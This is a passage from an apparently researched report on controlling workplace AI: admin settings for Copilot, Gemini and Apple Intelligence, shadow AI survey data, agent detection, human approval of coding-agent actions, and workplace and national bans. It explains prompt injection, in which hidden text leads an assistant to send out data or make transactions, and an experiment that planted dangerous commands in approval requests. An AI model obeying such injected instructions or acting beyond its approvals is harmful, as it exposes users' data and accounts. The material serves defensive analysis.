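The simplest way to restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Word, Excel and other Office programs, is not to buy it, since it is a paid add-on. *Turning off uninvited AI on corporate devices* (Kaminsky, 2026), a guide from the security company Kaspersky, notes that not assigning the licence blocks Copilot and saves money. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* reports only about 20 million paid Copilot seats, against more than 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. But staff without a licence may still have Copilot Chat, another assistant in Teams, Outlook and the Edge browser, which administrators have to block separately.

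Administrator policies, the central settings in a supplier's control panel, are more precise but scattered. Microsoft's policy page has over two thousand entries, and Kaminsky advises filtering them by the word "Copilot". Removing the assistant from Edge takes six settings. Administrators set five to "false" and the sixth to 1, although they might expect it to be 0. Chrome has a setting with the same name as the sixth, but the guide gives its value as 0, so it would be wise to test the result. Google's office suite has one switch for the Gemini assistant and another for "smart features", and Chrome has five more settings of its own.

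Device management software lets an organisation control settings on the phones and laptops it owns. Apple offers no single setting that turns off all of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Kaminsky lists ten settings, for features such as writing tools, email summaries and transcripts of notes. None of them affects an employee's own phone.

A network block covers personal devices only while they are connected to the office network. It also doesn't stop features that run entirely on the device. Microsoft advises against blocking Copilot's web addresses because doing so may break other parts of Microsoft 365.

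Organisations can use account permissions to control which accounts people sign in with and which outside services they connect. Kaminsky calls control over connected apps the "ultimate universal kill switch", but needed a second guide for assistants built into the suppliers' own products. Sign-in restrictions matter because many assistants have both work and personal versions. Microsoft lists six entry points for personal Copilot, including an app and several web addresses. It also lets organisations stop staff signing in to Microsoft 365 apps with a personal account.

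Each of these controls does roughly what its supplier promises, but "Copilot" and "Gemini" are each the name of a family of features, and no single control covers a whole family. In May 2026 a business customer reported on a Microsoft forum that Copilot still appeared in Word and Excel after several attempts to remove it (Bereket, 2026, *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization*). Bereket had looked for a Copilot option that did not exist, turned off optional online features, uninstalled the Copilot app and searched for a licence to remove. This is one person's experience, but anyone who started with the obvious controls could have had it.

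### Why the settings lapse

An off-switch can remain after the version of the feature it controls has been replaced, as happened with Microsoft's original off-switch for Copilot in Windows. In 2024, Microsoft's *Policy CSP* documentation said that users would not be able to use Copilot once an administrator enabled a policy called "Turn off Windows Copilot". Microsoft then replaced that version of Copilot. *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows*, Microsoft's notice to administrators, said that staff could reach the new version through the Microsoft 365 app, which came with every Windows PC. The notice also recommended the old off-switch as one of the steps in moving users to the new version.

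By September 2025, Prajwal Desai was warning in *Disable Copilot on Windows 11 using Intune and GPO* that Microsoft had deprecated the device management version of the policy. Deprecated features are usually no longer developed and may be withdrawn. Nine months later, Kaminsky's guide still directed administrators to the Windows Copilot policies. An organisation could therefore have the old policy correctly set on every machine while its staff could still use Copilot through a different app.

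Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) announces a newer policy that uninstalls the Copilot app. It works only if Microsoft 365 Copilot is also on the machine, the user did not install the Copilot app personally, and nobody has opened it for 28 days. These conditions suit Microsoft's stated aim of leaving each device with a single Copilot app, but they make the policy nearly useless as a security restriction, because it removes the app only from people who weren't using it. Users can also reinstall the app, according to Petri's *New Windows 11 Policy to Let Admins Remove Microsoft Copilot Automatically*. Office Watch's *Windows 11 Can Now Uninstall Copilot* adds that the policy does not affect Copilot inside Office programs or Edge, and that Windows itself may reinstall the Copilot apps after an update. Still, The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* describes the policy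 as the first officially supported way to remove an app that Microsoft had been switching on by default since 2023.

Updates can also reverse a default. Apple Intelligence was originally off until a user turned it on. In January 2025 Apple released iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3. The iOS update would enable Apple Intelligence automatically for new or upgrading users, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in MacTrast's *macOS Sequoia 15.3, iOS 18.3, and iPadOS 18.3 Updates*. Organisations that wanted it off and had relied on the default now had to act. The University of Pennsylvania's computing department, Penn ISC, suggested that administrators consider restricting the features through device management. The Mac update also added Genmoji, a tool for making custom emoji. It has its own off setting, so an administrator who had already blocked every existing feature would have had one more to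 block.

Exceptions weaken a restriction less visibly. A permission granted for one project stays in place after the project ends, until someone reviews it. There is little evidence on how often organisations review such permissions. The closest figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Users can write standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by June 2026, and that the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

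Many of these exceptions were very wide. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed so much that the effect was much the same. It doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of all users had let the agent run almost any command. SecurityBrief reports that the security company UpGuard reviewed permission files for coding agents and found that one in five developers let the agent delete files without restriction. Neither company's figures show how old the rules were or whether anyone had rechecked them.

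### Two restrictions offered by providers

Recall is a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the screen so users can search for something they remember seeing. Security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised it before its planned launch in 2024. In response, Microsoft decided to leave it off by default and keep the snapshots encrypted until the user proved their identity, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Windows Recall* (2024).

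Microsoft's *Manage Recall* explains that Windows removes Recall by default from computers that an organisation manages. An administrator has to allow the feature, and each user then has to agree to save snapshots. The administrator cannot agree on a user's behalf. If the administrator later withdraws permission, Windows deletes the snapshots.

Limiting what Recall captures is harder than leaving it off. Administrators can exclude particular websites, but Microsoft warns that parts of those sites may still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history. In April 2026, Microsoft announced another control, off by default, meant to keep sensitive content out of snapshots (Microsoft, 2026).

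Microsoft withdrew its block on macros for a few weeks because customers complained. It could restrict Recall more easily because hardly anybody was using it yet, so the restriction didn't disrupt any customer's existing work processes. This suggests that the best time to make a risky feature optional is before its release.

ChatGPT has the opposite default. OpenAI leaves the risky features on and offers Lockdown Mode as an optional restriction. The mode addresses *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the assistant follows them when it reads the text. Lockdown Mode tries to stop the assistant from then sending private data to the attacker, but it does not prevent the injection itself. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables the Deep Research tool and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online.

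OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 for large organisations, whose administrators assign it to chosen staff, and extended it to personal and small business accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as "not necessary for most users" and intended for people such as executives and security teams.

Lockdown Mode has gaps that a buyer could easily miss. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that the mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces run by an administrator, it does not automatically turn off every connected app, so the administrator has to decide which ones are safe. People on personal and small business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. This may make them more willing to leave it on otherwise, but they are most likely to turn it off when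 they need the web, which is when it would protect them.

Neither company seems to have published uptake figures. If most organisations leave defaults alone, as the history of macros suggests, both Recall and Lockdown Mode will be off in most of them.

### Checking what is running

An administrator can check whether a setting is in place, but that doesn't show what is happening on the machines. A network monitor detects an encrypted connection to a service but can't identify which program opened it. A software inventory lists installed products, but it would miss a working agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of code. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested how much a scanner on the computer itself could find.

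Security software often looks for suspicious behaviour when it has no list of names to go by. An agent keeps a connection to a model open and runs commands on the computer, which sounds distinctive. But software that downloads and installs other software does much the same. Canale and Soulis describe each program by a pair (*β*, *ι*), where *β* is its behaviour and *ι* is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Suppose program *a* is an agent and program *b* is an ordinary script that behaves identically but contacts a different service. A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must then give

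*f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*),

so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. The argument is almost trivial, and it leaves open how often real programs match this closely. A detector that measured finer details, such as the timing of messages, might tell many of them apart.

Canale and Soulis built 12 artificial agents that contacted real AI services and ran harmless commands. They also ran nine ordinary workloads, three of which were identical to an agent except for the service they contacted. They tested four detectors on one computer and repeated everything five times. Their own detector, Agent Detector, considers both a program's behaviour and the identity of the service it contacts. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

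| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three copies, but they also flagged a routine software installation. The detector that relied on product names could not have detected the artificial agents, because they were not products. It did recognise commercial agents on the same computer.

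Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after it made mistakes on the same test, and each scan ran seconds after the agent started, when it is easiest to identify. It also found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. The test shows that simple behaviour rules confuse agents with ordinary programs, but it can't show how well any detector would work across a company.

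Canale and Soulis also ran an experiment closer to normal use. Real agents work in bursts, so they used an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and disconnected in between. They scanned it 40 times at random moments, and the scanner detected it 15 times. The agent was connected during only 18 of the scans, so most of the misses happened because there was no connection to detect.

Repeated scans would make detection more likely. If each scan independently had a 37.5% chance of detecting the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* scans detected it would be 1 − 0.625ⁿ, or 76% after three scans and 98% after eight. An hourly scan could therefore find most agents of this kind that run all day, which is good enough for compiling a list. It is much less useful for enforcing a ban, because an agent could work for hours before anyone noticed. These rates also come from one artificial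 agent, and the scanner recognised some AI services less reliably than others.

The scanner can detect something correctly and still give a misleading result. When run with administrator rights, it reported two AI products as active because their background services were running, whether or not anybody was using them. It also once reported a product that was not installed, because the supplier had reused that product's old settings folder for something else. The scanner relies on a catalogue of 39 tools, and Canale and Soulis found that names, folders and web addresses change from month to month, so the check needs as much upkeep as the restriction.

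Agent Detector shows the user a notice about company policy, which the user has to acknowledge, but it does not block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the policy, and that blocking would push some of them towards tools the organisation cannot see. They did not test whether the notice changes anyone's behaviour.

They also argue that detection is becoming more urgent, because an agent can leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved, and some of these can create more. In their model, the number of unapproved items *X* changes each month according to

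*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ,

where *A* is the number of people using unapproved agents, *ρ* is how many items each of them creates, *δ* is the share of items that disappear, *φ* is the share that can act on their own and *σ* is how many new items each of those creates. If *σφ* is greater than *δ*, the total grows exponentially even if no more staff start using agents. In their illustration, *σφ* is 0.10 and *δ* is 0.05, so the total eventually grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. Raising *δ* to 0.15 stops the growth, but still leaves ten unapproved items per employee. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *σ*. If it is close to zero in real organisations, the exponential growth never starts.

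### Half of developers and a third of the footprint

Canale and Soulis argue that the problem is already large, citing a finding that 50.8% of developers had at least one *MCP server* installed. An MCP server is a program that makes a tool available to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. One server might let an agent search a company's files, and another might let it control a browser.

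The figure comes from Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026). Snyk, a security company, took the figure from scans, which makes it more reliable than a survey of what developers remember installing. But the scans covered only environments that Snyk could reach, including those of early users of its new product for controlling such tools, so they are not a random sample of developers. Developers are also far more likely than other staff to install tool servers.

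The 50.8% figure also doesn't show how many developers disobeyed their employers, because Snyk doesn't report what share had employers who forbade or approved these servers. Snyk says developers may install them outside any central inventory. It found a security problem in the set-up of one in seven developers who had a server, or about 7% of all developers scanned. The 50.8% does show how many places a restriction would have to reach. In the same data, 43% of developers used two or more AI coding tools, each of which may have its own settings and permissions.

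Canale and Soulis cite another Snyk figure that deserves more caution. Snyk (2026) announced that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains that Snyk counted agents, tool servers, datasets and other components as well as models, and the total was about three times what a list of models alone would show. A team that counted only models would therefore miss about two-thirds of the components, but the calculation doesn't measure how many teams do this.

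### When a restriction interrupts the work

An organisation can also keep an agent but require a person to approve its actions. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default. Requiring approval is attractive in theory because the organisation keeps nearly all of the agent's value and a person can stop anything dangerous.

In an earlier study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic found that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. In Anthropic's August figures, which cover users in general, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and when the agent did ask, users approved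 97% of requests.

A 97% approval rate would be fine if 97% of the requests were harmless, and most of them probably were. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous request, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

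The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a real database to protect. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent work for longer without supervision. But the artificial conditions can't easily explain the decline within sessions, because they also applied at the start, when testers refused more than three times as often. Adding the human to the automatic check would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six commands that the check had allowed.

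Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

The permission requests wore people out, much as the compliance budget would predict. Each took only a moment, but users could get dozens or hundreds a day, nearly all of them pointless. Users paid far more attention when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of those plans. That may be partly because plans are more often wrong, or because rejecting one is a normal part of the work. Even so, it suggests that a restriction should interrupt people rarely, and over something they have a reason to read. Engineers at the payroll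 company Gusto, a customer, had been turning permission checks off entirely because of the constant requests, and Gusto adopted auto mode to stop them from doing so.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It ignores the broadest standing exceptions users have written but does not delete them, so they apply again when someone switches to another mode. Administrators can set a different default for their whole organisation or disable auto mode. If a team relied on human approval as its safeguard but had never set it explicitly because it was already the default, the team lost that safeguard for new sessions unless its members had chosen their own default. On Anthropic's evidence, most such teams are probably safer as a result, though they did not choose the change.

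## What staff do when a tool is forbidden

Even if an administrator finds every setting that controls an AI feature and keeps it off, staff can still open a chatbot on their own phones. The benefit of a restriction depends heavily on how many do. Organisations have long had the same problem with other software.

### Why staff use unapproved tools

*Shadow IT* is hardware or software that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. When the software is an AI tool, it is called *shadow AI*. Employees usually turn to shadow IT when the approved tools do a task badly or not at all. For example, an employee whose company email rejects large attachments may send a client a file through a personal storage account. Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes most shadow IT to staff who are trying to do their jobs with inadequate equipment and may not realise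 they are creating a risk. Simon B (2023), a security researcher at the NCSC, concluded that technical controls solve only part of the problem and that organisations should find out what their users need.

Shadow AI seems to have similar causes. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water. At 26 of the 27, interviewees described unapproved AI use as common. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise documents or to look things up. Interviewees partly blamed slow approval. Some organisations plan spending four or five years ahead, while an employee can sign up for a chatbot in minutes. At one organisation, staff were already using ChatGPT when managers introduced a policy, and they kept using it afterwards.

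These are managers' impressions, and managers may be unaware of much of what their staff do. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. None of the Australian interviewees reported unapproved AI agents, but they may have missed some, because agents are hard to detect even with a scanner built for the purpose.

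Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with employees of a large multinational company and found that many did not follow the official security policy but still took security into account. Staff who thought a rule would stop them from doing their work often devised their own precautions, which the security team did not know about.

An employee might delete a customer's name from a document before pasting it into a chatbot. Such precautions can be weaker than staff believe, since the remaining details may still identify the customer. But if the employer has forbidden chatbots, the employee can't ask the security team whether the precaution is good enough without admitting to breaking the rule.

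### What the surveys asked

In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of 48,000 people around the world. Canale and Soulis report that 58% of the employees surveyed regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they had used it.

The 44% may include staff who broke their employer's policy without using a banned tool, for example by pasting confidential data into an approved assistant, so it does not measure how many staff defy bans. The 61% is even less informative about bans, because people also hide their AI use for other reasons. *Manage unapproved AI use*, Australian government guidance for employers, points out that some staff think using AI is cheating, or worry about looking lazy or less capable.

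A higher figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, which reported that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Microsoft commissioned the research company Censuswide to survey 2,003 UK employees in October 2025. The NCSC cited the figure nearly a year later, in September 2026, when it warned organisations about shadow AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Microsoft sells approved AI tools to employers, and the head of its UK business used the results to argue for them.

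Other surveys asked different questions of different people. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by Cybernews, a security news site, in which 59% of US employees used AI tools that their companies had not formally approved. The figure was 93% among executives and senior managers, which is a problem for any company that relies on managers to enforce a ban. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) gives a lower figure, 27%, for people who work in government. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports a poll about what people shared rather than which tools they used.

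| Source | Who answered | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work | 71% |
| Microsoft | The same employees | Used one every week | 51% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | Used AI tools without formal company approval | 59% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, in Canale and Soulis | Employees in a global survey of 48,000 people | Used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies | 44% |
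| ASIS International | 6,500 people in seven countries | Shared sensitive work information with AI tools | 43% |
| Butler | Government professionals | Used AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned | 27% |

Question wording alone can change the result a lot. Microsoft's figure falls from 71% to 51%, for the same people, if we count weekly use instead of any use ever. Someone who used ChatGPT once in 2023 to write a leaving card counts towards the 71% but hardly matters for security.

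The choice of respondents probably matters too, and Danish data provide a rough check. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a 2024 survey for which Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers chosen from official registers. About 25,000 gave complete answers. All worked in occupations where chatbots are especially useful, yet only 64% had ever used one for work, approved or not, and 35% used one weekly. Microsoft's figures for unapproved tools alone are higher than both, although its survey covered UK employees in general.

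Part of the difference could be real, since AI use grew in the year between the surveys and the two countries may differ. But a commercial poll about AI may also attract people who are keen on it. The poll is therefore better evidence that shadow AI is common than that 71% of British employees use it.

### Unapproved tools and forbidden tools

A tool can be unapproved without being forbidden. In the Danish survey, 6% of workers had employers that banned chatbots, 13% said there was no policy, 18% did not know the policy, and the rest were allowed or encouraged to use chatbots. A worker whose employer has no policy can use a personal chatbot account without breaking any rule on chatbots, but most of the surveys above would probably count that worker as a shadow AI user.

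If British employers had the same policies as Danish ones, at most 6 of Microsoft's 71 percentage points could come from people defying a complete ban. Some of the others may have broken narrower rules, such as a ban on one product or on pasting in customer data. But most of the 71% would work for employers that had not forbidden chatbots, so the figure cannot show that bans fail.

Some of the 18% who did not know their employer's policy may work under a ban that cannot deter them because they do not know it exists.

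### Chatbot use under different employer policies

A better test would compare workers whose employers forbid chatbots with similar workers whose employers do not. The Danish surveys come close. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of workers had used a chatbot for work if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% if it did not. Daily use was 21% with encouragement and 8% without. These figures adjust for differences in occupation, age, gender and experience.

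The surveys link each worker's answers to official records of their job and pay, but they rely on the worker's own account of the employer's policy. This seems a minor problem for measuring encouragement, because colleagues at the same workplace tended to agree on whether their employer encouraged chatbots. A larger problem is that enthusiastic staff may have prompted employers to encourage chatbots, in which case the 36-point gap overstates the effect of encouragement.

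The 47% figure covers workers under a ban, those whose employers tolerate chatbots, those with no policy and those who don't know. Workers under a ban are only about a tenth of this group (6% out of roughly 57%), so their behaviour has little effect on the average. The rate among the rest would be about 53% if no one under a ban had ever used a chatbot, and about 41% if all of them had. Both rates are plausible, so the average is almost no evidence of whether people obey bans.

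The survey data could help answer the question. About 1,500 of the 25,000 respondents said their employer did not allow chatbots, and respondents also reported how often they used one for work. Comparing those 1,500 with people in the same occupations whose employers had no policy would provide better evidence than any of the commercial polls. The comparison still could not isolate the effect of a ban, because employers that ban chatbots probably handle more sensitive data and may employ more cautious people.

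### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The closest thing to an experiment was a government order rather than an employer's ban. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian ChatGPT users' data, and the company blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines what happened to the work of programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

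They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They then measured how much Italians' output changed after the ban and subtracted the change elsewhere over the same days. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally. It works only if, without the ban, Italian output would have moved in line with output elsewhere.

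Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered while ChatGPT was still unavailable. Over the same period, data on Google searches and anonymity network use showed growing Italian interest in bypassing internet blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had quickly found ways around the ban, and that doing so had briefly disrupted their work.

The data on circumvention cover the whole country, so they do not show that the programmers whose output recovered had got around the block. Some may have switched to another AI tool or gone back to working without one. A 50% fall in output is also surprisingly large for the loss of a four-month-old tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study by the same authors of more than 36,000 GitHub users, found a more mixed pattern. Output rose briefly among less experienced Italian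 users, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% figure therefore deserves little weight, but the signs of circumvention do not depend on it.

It is unclear whether a workplace ban would have more or less effect than the Italian order. An employee who defies a workplace ban might be fired, a risk that programmers did not face when they got around OpenAI's block, because the order applied to OpenAI. But an employer's block usually covers only its own network and devices, so staff can get around it much more easily than OpenAI's, which also covered people's homes and phones.

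### A model in which prohibition cannot work

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) modelled five levels of control over the use of personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT for work. They reached a much stronger conclusion, that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this modelled result as a finding.

The model counts how many of seven types of security technology an organisation has in place. One type blocks particular websites, another looks for confidential data leaving the organisation, and another controls who can open which files. If *T* is the share of the seven in place, the remaining gap in the organisation's protection is

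*G* = *G*₀ × (1 − 0.9*T*).

*G*₀ is the gap with none of the seven in place. To set it, Bello and Hastings assume that an organisation can enforce only 25% of what existing AI risk frameworks cover when the accounts belong to employees, which makes *G*₀ about 0.77. The formula then gives these results:

| Level | Technologies in place (of 7) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
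| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 | 0.08 |

Bello and Hastings define prohibition (Level 1) as a written ban with no technology to enforce it, so *T* is zero and *G* equals *G*₀. They define the baseline as the gap at Level 1, so prohibition leaves the gap at the baseline whatever the parameters. The model has no level for an organisation without any policy, so it cannot show whether a ban is better than no policy.

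They tested the model by varying the 25% assumption between 15% and 40%. The gap at Level 1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.63, but the gap still shrank at every level. As they acknowledge, that pattern follows from the model's structure, and they describe its numbers as directional rather than measured. They left out the effects of policy, training and workplace culture because they could not defensibly quantify them. That was reasonable, but it means the model omits the main way a ban could work, which is by persuading people to stop.

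Blocking AI websites also doesn't count at Level 1 of the model, because that technology first appears at Level 3. An organisation that forbids chatbots and blocks their websites has one of the seven technologies, so its gap would be 0.67. The conclusion about prohibition applies only to unenforced bans.

The formula for macros, 1 − *s* × *e*, would be a better starting point, where *s* is the share of chatbot use that continues after a ban and *e* is how risky that use is compared with before. If half of the use stops and the rest is no riskier than before, the ban prevents half of the harm. If the rest moves to personal phones and becomes twice as risky, the ban prevents none. Bello and Hastings in effect assume that *s* × *e* is 1. Nobody seems to have measured either number for a workplace ban on AI.

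### Why a ban might still help

There is some evidence that *s* is below 1. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), an earlier paper from the Danish project, is based on a 2023 survey of 18,000 workers. It reports that workers saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT but that employer restrictions often hindered them. If restrictions had no effect on behaviour, few workers would have named them as an obstacle.

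The one Australian organisation that reported no shadow AI attributed this to blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively. It blocked them soon after ChatGPT became popular, before staff had much chance to get used to using it. This is a single case, and managers could easily have missed chatbots on personal phones. But the timing may well matter, because staff elsewhere kept habits they had formed before there was a policy.

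A ban is also likely to stop occasional users more easily than daily users, who lose more by giving the tool up. In the Danish data, 47% of workers without encouragement had used a chatbot for work, but only 8% used one daily. Those daily users presumably account for a large share of the use, so a ban might halve the number of users while leaving most of the use in place.

Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the penalty. Employers can monitor their networks and devices, and some do. At one of the Australian organisations, software that looks for confidential data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that several organisations preferred monitoring to blocking, because they worried that a block would push staff onto personal devices, where nobody could see what they were doing or discuss it with them.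 Those organisations usually responded to mistakes with training rather than punishment, which may encourage honesty but also weakens deterrence.

A clear ban also has legal advantages. It removes doubt about what staff may do, which makes it easier to discipline someone who ignores it, and it gives the employer something to show a client or regulator. But a ban can't undo a leak. Bello and Hastings describe a US community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered the incident serious enough to report in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

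A ban that some staff ignore can still be worthwhile where a single mistake could do serious harm. A law firm that stops half of its staff from pasting case files into public chatbots has substantially reduced its risk, provided that the other half don't become more careless as a result. The same ban would make less sense at a firm whose staff mostly use chatbots to polish marketing copy.

### Offering an approved alternative

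Security agencies increasingly advise employers to give staff an alternative to forbidden tools. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the NCSC says that employees often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones do not meet their needs or policies are unclear or too restrictive. Infosecurity Magazine reports that David Chismon of the NCSC said organisations cannot hope to block every AI tool. The agency advises them to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it.

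Giving staff an approved tool does not always stop them using unapproved ones. Many of the Australian organisations had introduced Microsoft Copilot or something similar. Interviewees thought this had reduced the risk, but staff still used public chatbots. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. If both percentages describe the same group, at least 12% used both.

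Habit may be part of the reason. When Microsoft asked UK employees why they used unapproved tools, 41% said they were used to them from their personal lives, while 28% said their company did not provide an approved option. Buying an approved chatbot gives staff an option but does not necessarily change their habits. It may help if the chatbot is the one they already use at home.

In the Danish data, workers were more likely to have used a chatbot for work if their employer provided one. The share was 41% among workers whose employer offered no chatbot, training or encouragement, 57% where the employer provided only a chatbot, and 93% where it also provided training and encouragement. These figures include approved tools, so they do not show whether unapproved use rose or fell.

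Humlum and Vestergaard also recorded which products people used. Where the employer provided a standard chatbot, 30% of workers used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 24% elsewhere. Many employers' chatbots are versions of ChatGPT, so much of that use may have been approved. Employers were less likely to choose Google's Gemini or the search assistant Perplexity, and weekly use of these was no lower where the employer provided a chatbot (2% against 1% for Gemini, and 1% in both cases for Perplexity). There is therefore no sign that the employer's chatbot displaced its rivals, but few people used those rivals anyway, and employers that buy a chatbot may already have staff who are keener on AI.

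The number of staff who switch from unapproved tools matters because an approved tool also attracts people who were not using AI before. Suppose that 40 out of 100 employees use an unapproved chatbot, each adding one unit of risk, and the employer introduces an approved one that is a quarter as risky. If 25 of the 40 switch completely and 20 other people start using it, the total risk falls from 40 units to 15 + (45 × 0.25), or about 26. If only 5 switch and the same 20 people start, it rises to 35 + (25 × 0.25), or about 41. In the second case, the employer has spent money on a safer tool and ended up with slightly more risk, although its staff may also be getting more work done.

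An employer can get more staff to switch by combining the two approaches. Some of the Australian organisations restricted public chatbots only after they had given staff an approved one. With this order, staff have less reason to get around the block, because they can still do the task they were using a chatbot for. It also lets the employer count visits to public chatbots from its network before and after each change, although the count would miss anyone who had moved to a phone.

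## What organisations did when told to block AI tools

An employer could learn a good deal about whether a block worked by counting visits to public chatbots before and after it, but public information about bans on AI tools is usually much less detailed. A company or government tells staff to stop using a tool, a journalist sees the memo, and headlines report a ban. Such a ban is announced but not verified until somebody checks the machines or the network traffic and finds that the tool is gone or can't connect.

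Bans on AI browsers, built-in assistants, an agent called OpenClaw and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek differ considerably in how thoroughly anyone checked compliance. The useful questions about each ban are who gave the instruction, whether it was binding, whether anyone enforced it technically, what anyone measured afterwards, and whether the organisation later relaxed it.

### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

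An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. Perplexity released one called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October. In December Gartner, a research company that advises large organisations on technology, issued a non-binding recommendation to keep all such browsers out of the workplace. *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025) quotes its instruction to chief information security officers (CISOs): "CISOs must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

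Gartner objected mainly to the assistant's sidebar and its ability to carry out transactions, according to Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban*, a commentary that opposed the advice. The sidebar automatically sends the employee's current page, browsing history and open tabs to the browser company's servers, and Gartner considered this kind of data loss "irreversible and untraceable". The assistant's ability to act makes prompt injection more dangerous, because a hijacked assistant can make payments or send out confidential data from any account the employee is logged in to.

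Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists further worries: the assistant might book the wrong flights, a phishing site might trick it into giving away a password, or employees might tell it to complete their compulsory security training. Gartner also complained that the default settings favoured convenience over security. It expected the assistant's mistakes to remain a concern whatever else improved, so it thought organisations with little tolerance for risk might need a longer block.

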